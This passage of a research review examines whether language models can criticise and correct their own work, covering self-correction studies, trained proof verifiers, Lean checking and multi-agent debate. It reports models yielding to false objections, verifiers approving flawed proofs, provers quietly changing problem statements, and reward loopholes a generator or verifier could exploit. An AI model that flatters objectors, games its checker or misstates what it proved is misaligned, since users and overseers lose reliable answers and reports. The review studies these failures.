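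Candussio found that asking the same model to reason step by step and answer once worked nearly as well as the best version of the three-part method on that set of questions and a related one. Most of the gain apparently came from letting the model reason at all. The three-part method had a clearer advantage on a harder set with many more options, where it beat step-by-step reasoning by 2 to 16 points, depending on the model.

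In the basic version, almost all the improvement came at the antithesis stage, and the synthesis added only 0.6 to 2.5 points on average. In a version that first quoted the relevant passages, the synthesis lowered the accuracy of three of the five models by more than two points. Candussio also tried an antithesis that stated its conclusion more confidently, which changed accuracy by less than one point.

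Neither study can show whether arguing against an answer works better than the same amount of ordinary reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to let a model generate a fixed amount of text and compare three ways of using it: arguing against its answer, reviewing the answer without an opponent, and solving the problem from scratch several times and choosing the most common answer.

### Repaired formatting that passes for correction

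Even a real rise in the score may not mean that the model changed its answer. In most tests, a program looks for the final answer in an agreed place and marks the response wrong if it finds nothing there. Suppose a model works out that the answer is 42 but reaches its length limit before writing it there, so the program marks it wrong. When the researchers ask the model to review its work, it writes "42" in the right place, and they count this as a corrected mistake.

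Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They divided each change in accuracy into the part from questions where the program could read both answers and the part from questions where it could read only one. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, seemed to gain 14.5 points by reviewing its answers to a multiple-choice exam. But the program could not read about a fifth of the model's first answers. On questions where it could read both answers, the net gain was only 0.8 points.

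Chen and colleagues then took the model's existing reasoning from before and after the review and forced each version to end with one of the option letters. With every answer readable, the gain was 5.3 points. They can't say for certain why the gain is still above 0.8. The review may have helped on some of the questions with unreadable answers, or the forced ending may have given the model another chance to think.

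The same problem can make self-correction look harmful. A 2-billion-parameter model's score on school maths appeared to fall 21 points when it reviewed its answers, because many of the reviews ran out of space before stating a result. With repaired prompts, the loss was under two points. Some early reports that self-correction does harm may therefore need rechecking too.

Some changes were real. The smallest models often switched from one readable answer to another, usually for the worse, and the larger models made small gains on short factual questions. Chen and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' extended reasoning mode, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length. Stav and colleagues excluded cases in which a model returned no response, but that would not exclude responses whose answers the program couldn't read.

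### Preferring one's own answer

A model that favours its own answers will miss faults in them. To show that a model has this bias, researchers need an independent measure of quality, since a good model's answers may be better than the alternatives. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models, including GPT-4, rated their own news summaries above those by people or other models. Training models to recognise their own writing strengthened this preference.

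Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause of this bias in the same year. The models they tested gave higher ratings than people did to text the models found easy to predict, whoever had written it. A model's own answers are usually easy for it to predict, so it could favour them without recognising them. If this is right, hiding who wrote an answer wouldn't remove the bias, but a critic with different training might.

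The larger models in Chen and colleagues' experiments changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers on most tasks. These counts don't show whether the models were biased towards their own answers or had checked them and been unable to find mistakes.

A model's ability to explain a mistake well isn't strong evidence that it could have avoided it. After each matching session, Lee revealed the writers' true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 blamed stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. This was a fair diagnosis, because the 17-year-old had written formally and most models took him for an adult. Yet in the basic version of the test, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six models, 23%, and the highest average confidence, 88%.

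### Giving way to a mistaken objector

Models can also abandon a right answer because someone objects. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. A September 2026 news release from the University of Arizona, *Study*, describes tests of seven models in long conversations. The researchers repeated false statements, argued with increasing force, and gave the models a second chance to correct their errors.

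GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models did worse on obscure topics. Some accepted a false statement, rejected it, and then accepted it again within one conversation. These are old models, so the results are weak evidence of how readily current ones accept false statements.

Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. The University of Arizona researchers also rated one of the four, DeepSeek-R1, the most persuadable, partly because it often replied with sarcasm that they could not interpret reliably. A model that gives in to every challenge might also correct every error, so a perfect correction score doesn't show that a model can tell good objections from bad ones.

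In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, Abbasloo (2026) uses thesis, antithesis and synthesis to test models rather than help them. A model answers a question, a second copy must contradict the answer even if the answer is right, and the first copy then reconciles the two. All 21 models lost accuracy. On school maths, GPT-5-chat's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.2%, while o3's fell only from 97.1% to 93.6%.

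Since nearly all the first answers were right, most of the objections must have been wrong, so the maths test mainly measured resistance to bad objections and gave the models little chance to show that they could accept good ones. Some of the loss may also come from obedience, because a model told to reconcile a right answer with a wrong one may look for a compromise. The test is also easier for a model whose copy fails to object. For o3, the second answer differed from the first 95% of the time, compared with 29% for the smaller o3-mini, which lost 4.5 points. This makes the small loss more impressive for o3.

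The wording of the prompt seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o lost almost 12 points on these maths problems in Abbasloo's test, but did slightly better than usual on the same kind of problem with Abdali and colleagues' method. This may be because the opponent in Abdali and colleagues' method has to correct a specific defect, while the one in Abbasloo's test only has to contradict.

A fair test would give a model good and bad objections to both right and wrong answers, and report how often it changed its answer in each case. One of Reitich's experiments comes close. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems alone, and Mistral solved 34.6%. Each model then attempted the problems again after reading the other's worked solutions.

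When Mistral and Llama read each other's solutions, neither model's overall score showed how well it distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Mistral read Llama's mostly good solutions and fixed 263 of its own 327 wrong answers, while breaking only 10 of its 173 right ones. It reached 85.2%, but it would have scored 83.8% by copying Llama every time. Llama read Mistral's mostly bad solutions, fixed 32 of its own wrong answers and broke 114 right ones. Its score fell to 67.4%, but copying Mistral every time would have lowered it to 34.6%, so Llama must have rejected many of the bad solutions.

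### When the feedback is exact

Most of these difficulties come from the critic, which may miss mistakes or invent them. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can revise well when the criticism is perfect. They gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as using an exact number of words, putting certain words in certain positions, or writing a set number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, a program listed every rule the draft broke. The models could revise up to eight times.

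GPT-5.6 Sol ended up meeting all the rules in 99.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%. But Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, succeeded in 76% of tasks, more than several much larger or newer models. It also did far better at revising other models' drafts than the models that had written them, so its advantage didn't depend on starting with a better draft.

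Jiang and colleagues also tested how models responded to a single request to add or remove words. One of the Qwen3 models typically left the word count unchanged when the program prompted it to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20.

Between 79% and 90% of the failed attempts, depending on the kind of rule, included a draft identical to an earlier one. Some of Wason's students similarly announced the same wrong rule twice. When Jiang and colleagues erased the earlier conversation and kept only the current draft and the list of faults, two models that were stuck on length tasks became over 40 percentage points more likely to produce something new on the next try. But their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, because a new draft could easily be wrong in a new way.

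The strongest models have almost no trouble with these tasks. Outside such tests, few answers come with a program that lists every fault, so researchers have trained separate verifiers to look for them.

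## Can a model be trained to criticise its own work?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with satisfiability puzzles. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Where it exists, a model that often gives bad answers may still be able to identify the good ones, and researchers can use that ability in training.

Proofs are harder to check. As *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test. The error in a bad proof may be anywhere in dozens of pages. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only to reach the right final answer often called a proof valid despite obvious flaws.

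Judging is easier once someone has named the suspected fault. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked a fairly weak model to judge research-level proofs, first as a whole and then one suspected error at a time. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating good from bad, the model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on named errors. Finding the fault therefore seems to be much of what makes criticism difficult.

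### The first trained critics

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and larger models wrote more helpful ones. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which looked for bugs in code. On naturally occurring bugs, assessors preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

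SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method from the same year, trained models to correct their own answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) recounts that training a model only to imitate examples of corrections tends to fail, partly because the mistakes in the examples differ from the ones the model later makes. SCoRe instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

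### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The Chinese company DeepSeek took on the problem of invented faults in DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. Experts scored model-written proofs of competition problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. A verifier learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was one minus the distance between its score and the experts' score.
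2. This left a loophole, because a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the reasons. So experts also graded the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the faults in a report were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.
3. A generator learned to write a proof followed by a report on its own proof, in the same format as the verifier's reports.

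The second stage raised the average grade of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, so part of the rise may only show that the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier grades highly.

The third stage was necessary because an untrained generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Its new reward was:

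reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is one minus the distance between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's score, multiplied by a grade for the quality of the report. If the report gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
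|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A generator receives no reward if it rates a flawed proof as perfect, 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaw, and 1 if it produces a correct proof and rates it as correct. The best strategy is therefore to look for faults and fix them before finishing.

However, under this formula the generator does best by calling a proof correct whenever it is more likely to be correct than flawed. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. Calling it correct earns an average of 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 from the self-assessment term, and calling it flawed earns 0.096. A mathematician who wanted to build on the proof would need much better odds.

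The generator also learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly, and a proof with an error that the verifier misses earns full marks. As the generator improved, Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on the new proofs. To label a proof, they ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. If enough reports of a fault held up, the proof got the lowest score from any run. If no run found a genuine fault, it got full marks, a score of 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human scoring. The labels agreed well with experts' judgements in the researchers' checks, but a proof with an error that every run missed would have been labelled correct in the training data.

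Experts graded the final model's proofs on past competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, its report usually identified the real faults in its proof. These results don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because the system also used a lot of computation. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

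### A generator, a verifier and a reviser

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, from early 2026, assigns writing and checking to separate agents. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) describe its loop in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier examines it. If the verifier finds no fault, the solution is the final answer. If it finds small faults, a reviser repairs them and the verifier checks again. If it finds a critical flaw, the generator starts over. The system gives up after a set number of attempts.

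All three agents use the same underlying model, so it isn't obvious why separating them should help. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that a model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing once they separated its answer from the reasoning that led to it. They guess that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long train of thought may act like supporting evidence and make a wrong conclusion look more probable than it is. The second guess fits how journals work, since referees see the paper but not the months of work that convinced its author.

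Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, on 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight of them, using the same underlying model and about twice as much computation. This suggests that the separate verifier helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because the researchers chose only problems it had solved.

Aletheia often declines to answer. On 30 olympiad-style problems, it returned 29 solutions, which scored 96%. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, since checking a bad proof can take days.

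Aletheia also attempted First Proof twice, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Both runs left the same four problems unanswered. For each of the other six, most experts judged the better of the two answers correct. But one run had only four acceptable answers and the other had five, so experts did not accept three of the twelve answers that the system had approved.

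### When experts checked the verifier's approvals

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, using problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, the team gave Aletheia all 700 problems that a public database listed as open. Its verifier let through 212 answers. Human mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200 of them and found that 137, or 68.5%, were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 answered the intended question, and eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

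*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since some of the 13 were found in old papers and some of the 700 were not really open. The 137 rejected answers are more informative about the verifier. It saved the mathematicians from reading 700 answers, but more than two-thirds of the proofs it approved were wrong. Nobody knows how many correct proofs it threw away. The underlying model was also weaker than the one Google had a month or two later.

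QED, an open-source system, has a much better record on a smaller test. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 18 research projects from mathematicians who knew of no solution. In the runs that used GPT-5.5, QED's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields then accepted all 17. Across all runs, the system solved five of the 18 projects, and experts compared three of the results to work published in specialist journals.

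Seventeen proofs is a small sample. If a tenth of the verifier's approvals were wrong, it would still get 17 right in a row about one time in six. The proofs are also probably not independent, since they come from only a few solved projects.

QED's checks may explain some of the difference from Aletheia. Its verifier first compares the statement proved with the original problem, word by word. An and colleagues added this step because provers sometimes changed the problem without saying so, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. The pupils in Lakatos's classroom also changed the theorem, but they did so openly. The verifier then checks whether each cited theorem appears in its source, and only then goes through the argument line by line. The problems also came directly from living mathematicians, so there was less doubt about their meaning than about the meaning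 of Erdős's problems.

An and colleagues warn that a model tends to miss subtle flaws in proofs by another copy of itself, even when the checker can't see the first copy's reasoning. Yet in these runs, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs. Detailed instructions may make up for some shared blind spots.

### The cost of strictness

A verifier that rejected every proof would never approve a bad one, so it has to be judged on both how many flawed proofs it catches and how many valid proofs it accepts. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested 21 research-level proofs, ten of which were flawed. An AI system that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of these. A stricter method, which had to write out the full justification for every step, caught all ten but failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of the three relied on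 a convention that specialists take for granted but the system did not assume.

Nie and colleagues measure how many invalid proofs a verifier can reject while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Their system, OSVerify, uses one agent to point out possible errors and another to decide whether each is real and serious. It rejected 58% of invalid research-level proofs, compared with 36% for a method that asks the same model for 16 separate verdicts on the whole proof and counts the votes.

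Suppose 100 proofs, five of them valid, are screened before an expert reads them. With voting, about 61 invalid proofs would still reach the expert, compared with 40 with OSVerify. That is a real reduction, but most of the expert's reading would still be wasted. The researchers used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so stronger models should do better on these proofs.

Mistaken approvals matter more when a system builds on its own results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a system in which a team of agents adds facts to a shared store after a verifier approves them. One of its proofs depended on 499 such facts. If each approved fact had an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 499 were true would be below 1%.

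### What a proof checker adds

Lean removes most of this uncertainty. It is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Fluent writing does not affect the check, which remains as reliable over millions of lines as over a few. But someone has to translate everything into Lean, including definitions that mathematicians normally leave to the reader, and only a small part of the research literature has been translated.

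The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translated it but left out the requirement that the numbers be prime, Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of the resulting trivial statement.

Real mistakes are harder to spot. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, had AI agents translate 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Lean accepted nearly all the translations as well-formed, but only about 57 to 62% of them, depending on the model, kept the original meaning. Sometimes the mistake is in the original statement. Aletheia correctly solved one Erdős problem as printed, and experts then realised that Erdős had misstated it.

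Lean cannot judge novelty either. In the Erdős study, the hardest step for the experts was finding out whether someone had already published a solution. One solution appeared in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they were solving an Erdős problem. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the experts searched, and a later version of the team's other paper gives four. Feng and colleagues also worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit.

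The most publicised proof of September 2026 raised questions about credit. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. After 88 hours they had proved that a flow can "blow up", so that part of the fluid moves infinitely fast, and another model translated the proof into Lean in 17 more hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI began after hearing rumours about related work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have benefited from work the pair had done using OpenAI's models. Both teams relied heavily on ideas from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

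People also disagree about what the proof settled. Quanta Magazine presents it as the solution to a famous prize problem. Liu regards it as an easier and less interesting variant because it lets an outside force act on the fluid. Liu also notes a dispute over whether the Lean statement captures the informal one. A proof checker can't resolve any of these arguments.

### 650 failed ideas

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes early failures in more detail than most accounts of AI mathematics, which focus on the finished proof. In the summer of 2026, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on a single line.

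Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Two developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 looked for new ideas without success. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The subagents tested claims against known zeros, searched for counterexamples, and re-proved the result from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had found the result before.

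They showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but they did not prove the hypothesis. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the argument, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude worked with another staff member to produce a Lean proof.

The staff member's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks these helped because Claude had started out too sceptical about its chances. If so, its self-criticism was a serious mistake, since without the second prompt it would have stopped without a result.

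Anthropic published the paper and an appendix in which Claude explains how it reached the result, though the model's own account may not match what happened. Anthropic's post gives only totals for the discarded ideas and the 13 validators, so it doesn't show how many errors the validators caught or whether any of the 650 ideas deserved another look. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it isn't evidence of how good the criticism was along the way.

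The record did not last long. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. According to Liu, the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with a short explanatory note. Nobody will read a proof that long line by line, so a proof checker is the only practical way to verify it.

Other results are released without a complete formal check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of which had not yet been verified. Within days, three were withdrawn because of a sign error and 14 were revised. Chen and colleagues counted 121 problems in theoretical computer science in that collection. Of these, 22 had no complete Lean proof, and their system completed proofs for three of the 22. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed. The main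 conclusions still held after correction, but OpenAI's own models had missed the mistakes.

### Does the skill carry over?

Training can improve a model's criticism of mathematical proofs to some extent. Nie and colleagues used mostly competition problems to train the part of OSVerify that judges proposed errors. On new competition problems, the share of bad proofs it rejected rose from 70% to 90%. On research-level proofs, which were absent from its training, the share rose only from 58% to 62%.

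Evidence from neighbouring subjects is weaker. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* describes seven small models that learned to flag and repair faulty steps in school and competition maths. The researchers then gave them 272 undergraduate problems from science, engineering and mathematics, which also had known answers. The fullest version of the training raised accuracy by 0.2 to 8.8 points. But the model that gained 8.8 points gained 7.7 with the first stage of training alone, which taught it to prefer correct steps, not to correct itself.

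It is much less clear what would happen in subjects where nobody can check the answer. DeepSeek's method began with experts who could read a proof and largely agree on whether it was sound. An expert who reads Anna's report on the roundabout can't tell from the text whether a factory closure explains the fall in crashes, because that depends on traffic records. A critic trained on experts' ratings of such reports might learn to raise objections that experts find persuasive, whether or not they are true.

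The early critics worked outside mathematics too, but on tasks where people could still check the output, by running code or comparing a summary with the original text. Researchers could test whether trained self-criticism helps without such a check by using claims whose truth became known only later, such as forecasts, and seeing whether the critic's objections picked out the ones that turned out to be false.

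## Do models that argue with one another beat a simple vote?

A model that checks its own work may miss its mistakes. But it often gives different answers when it attempts a question several times, because its output is partly random. In 2023 several research groups tried to use these differences by having copies of a model read and respond to one another's answers.

### Debate and its cheaper rival

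Researchers call this multi-agent debate, and Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard version. As *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) describes it, each copy of the model first answers the question and gives its reasons, then receives all the answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, the copies usually agree. There is no separate judge, and if the copies still disagree, the most common answer is normally chosen. In early experiments, this worked better than self-correction by a single model. Tian Liang and colleagues encouraged the models in their version to disagree, because otherwise they quickly settled on one solution.

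A debate between five agents starts with five answers, so it might beat a single model just by having more answers to choose from. To test whether the arguing helps, researchers compare debate with majority voting, in which a model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer wins.

Voting can make a model much more accurate. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If its attempts are independent, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. Arguing would be most useful in these cases, if a good argument from the minority could get the majority to switch.

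### An urn with five balls

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proposes a mathematical model of debate in which each agent has a number for every possible answer. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution defined by these numbers, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. On average, the chance of each answer equals its number divided by the sum of the agent's numbers. After each round, the agent looks at its own answer and those of the other agents it can see, and adds one to an answer's number each time that answer appears.

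This works much like an urn. Put in three balls marked "right" and two marked "wrong". Draw one, then return it with another of the same kind. There is a 3/5 chance of drawing a right ball, which makes the share of right balls 4/6, and a 2/5 chance of drawing a wrong one, which makes it 3/6. The expected share is therefore

3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5,

which is where it started.

The expected share of right balls also stays the same with more agents. If the urn contains S balls, a share p of them right, and the agents give n answers, they add pn right balls on average. The expected share becomes (pS + pn) / (S + n), which is again p. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Choi and colleagues proved that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if it always equals the average belief of the agents that agent can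 see. Identical agents that all see one another's answers meet this condition.

The share of right balls in any particular urn still changes. If the drawing goes on indefinitely, 31% of these urns end up with mostly wrong balls, and even a very large vote from one of them would get the wrong answer. A large vote of independent draws from the original urn would almost always be right. Debate can therefore make the group's decision worse without changing the average agent's accuracy, because the agents come to share the same mistakes.

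The theorem does not account for the quality of anyone's reasons, because agents in this model only count answers. Anna changed her claim about the roundabout because of one good objection, which no agent in the urn model could do. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models respond to reasons.

### What happened on the benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested two small models from 2024 on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. This table gives their average accuracy, in percent, when five agents either voted immediately or debated first and then voted:

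| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | Two rounds | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Voting had the best average score for both models, and longer debates did worse. Voting also took less computation, since each agent wrote only one answer. Debate scored higher on some subjects, such as medicine for Qwen, where it got 80.5% against 79.4% for voting. Restricting which agents could see one another's answers, as in Zollman's ring of doctors, made no consistent difference. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate were nearly tied on the four sets of questions tested.

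The theorem fits some of these results better than others. On medicine, the average Qwen agent was right 80.2% of the time in both the first round and the fifth. On formal logic, accuracy fell from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic, it stayed near 50%, but a single Qwen agent working alone scored 81%. Reading the other answers therefore seems to have lowered accuracy at the first exchange, whereas the theorem predicts no change on average.

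Some of debate's earlier successes may have come from how researchers extracted the models' final answers. Debate beat the vote by 75% to 67% on school maths problems when Choi and colleagues used the same extraction method as Du's group, but the vote won by 94% to 89% when they required a standard answer format. As with self-correction, a second attempt can raise the score by restating an existing answer in a form that can be extracted.

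Choi and colleagues also tried a version of debate in which any agent that had found the right answer kept it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 83%, so agents in the ordinary debates were abandoning many right answers. But the method requires knowing the right answers in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents kept an answer if it matched the previous majority, scored about 76% after two rounds, slightly less than voting without debate.

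### Starting with more varied answers

If no agent starts with the right answer, none of them might argue for it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, therefore sampled ten answers from a model and chose five that included as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, the chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79% to 91%.

A short proof shows that making debates more likely to start with more distinct answers cannot reduce the overall chance of success, provided that debates with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to succeed. The overall chance is an average over all debates, and the change gives more weight to those at least as likely to succeed.

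The case for variety depends mostly on this assumption, which can fail. Suppose eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways. Choosing five of them for variety keeps both wrong answers, so the right answer's share drops from 80% to 60%. Choosing for variety helps when the right answer is rare.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, debate with varied starting answers beat the ordinary vote in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in five. The average gain was about one percentage point. The debate method drew ten answers to the vote's five, so some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

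### Giving more weight to confident answers

An agent could also give confident answers more weight. Return to the urn, and suppose that a right answer adds two balls because its author is confident, while a wrong one adds only one. The expected share of right balls then rises from 60% to 63%:

3/5 × 5/7 + 2/5 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63.

If the wrong answers are the confident ones, the share falls to 57%. More generally, Zhu and colleagues proved that for identical agents that all see one another, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round when confident answers are more likely to be right.

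Models often fail to meet that condition. In Lee's test with handwritten texts, most models were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, or more so. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train agents to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. An agent that stated confidence w scored log(w) if its answer was right and log(1 − w) if it was wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time averages −0.67 if it states 60% and −0.98 if it states 90%, so it scores best by stating its true accuracy. The agents also earned a reward for correct answers.

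With this training and varied starting answers, debate beat the vote in all 16 comparisons, by about 2.5 points on average. Some of that improvement came from training the agents to choose between answers, since agents trained to do this without the confidence reward scored only about 1.6 points lower. The ordinary vote appears to have used the untrained model, so the results don't show how well the trained model would have done by voting alone.

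### Training agents to judge an argument

The urn model leaves out what an agent learns by thinking about the other answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this as a "private critique", which works like an extra ball that the agent adds to the urn.

If the extra ball is right 60% of the time, the expected share stays at 60%, because the critique adds nothing to the agent's existing belief. If it is right 90% of the time, the expected number of right balls becomes 3 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 4.5 out of seven, or 64%. The general formula is:

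expected new belief = old belief + critique advantage / new total

The critique advantage is the weight that the critique is expected to give the right answer, minus the weight it would give if it only repeated the agent's old belief. Here it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the belief rises by 0.3/7, or about four percentage points. In the next round the total is nine, so the same advantage adds only about three. The proof adds one term to the martingale calculation. The other agents' answers still cancel out on average, so only the critique changes the expected belief.

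As agents debate, their answers grow more alike, which makes a vote less useful. Liu and colleagues measure this by the effective number of voters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. This would explain why debate often improves results at first and then makes them worse.

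To train the critique, Liu and colleagues had a model solve a maths problem several times. They usually picked one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, then had the model read both and answer again. They rewarded the model with +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, both in the first attempts and after it had read the two solutions. Before this training, one round of debate between five copies of Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 points lower than their initial vote, averaged over four sets of competition problems. After training, debate scored 4.9 points higher than the initial vote, 61.6% against 56.7%.

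This is the clearest evidence here that models can learn to benefit from one another's arguments. But a plain vote by the same trained model averaged 65.0%, with 32 attempts at each problem in three of the four sets and four attempts in the other. Each debate produced ten answers, and the amounts of computation differed too much to show which method uses it better. It is also possible that the model learned to recognise sound mathematics and would do less well on subjects where good and bad arguments look alike.

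### When one good answer outweighs four votes

A second theory, published in 2025 by T. Hu, Z. Tan and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful conclusion than the urn model. As Yoa, Sim and colleagues describe it in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), the theory assumes that each agent's response reflects an underlying idea about the problem. The other agents cannot see this idea directly, so they use Bayes' rule to infer it from all the responses.

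Suppose four agents misread a problem and choose the wrong answer, A, while a fifth carefully derives the right answer, B. A vote would choose A by four to one. Now consider an agent that reads all five responses and starts out considering A and B equally likely. Each of the four responses for A is twice as likely if A is correct as if B is, so together they favour A by 2⁴ = 16 to one. The derivation is 100 times as likely if B is correct. The agent would therefore favour B by 100 to 16, a probability of 86%.

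In the theory, a "correct seed" is a response that clearly favours the right idea. If there is one at the start, debate is more likely than the initial vote to end with the right answer, under some further conditions. A persuasive mistake could outweigh four sound answers in the same way. The theory also assumes that responses are independent once the underlying idea is known, which can't be quite true of agents that copy one another.

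The two theories are compatible because they describe different agents. Choi's model gives every answer equal weight, while the other gives a strong derivation more weight than a weak one. Yoa and colleagues conclude that debate is worthwhile only when an agent is likely to contribute something better than another vote. In their system, one model answers first and consults others, one at a time, only if it gave low probability to the words of its own answer. This probability tracked accuracy better than many models' stated confidence does. On one set of maths problems, answers with a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those below 0.5.

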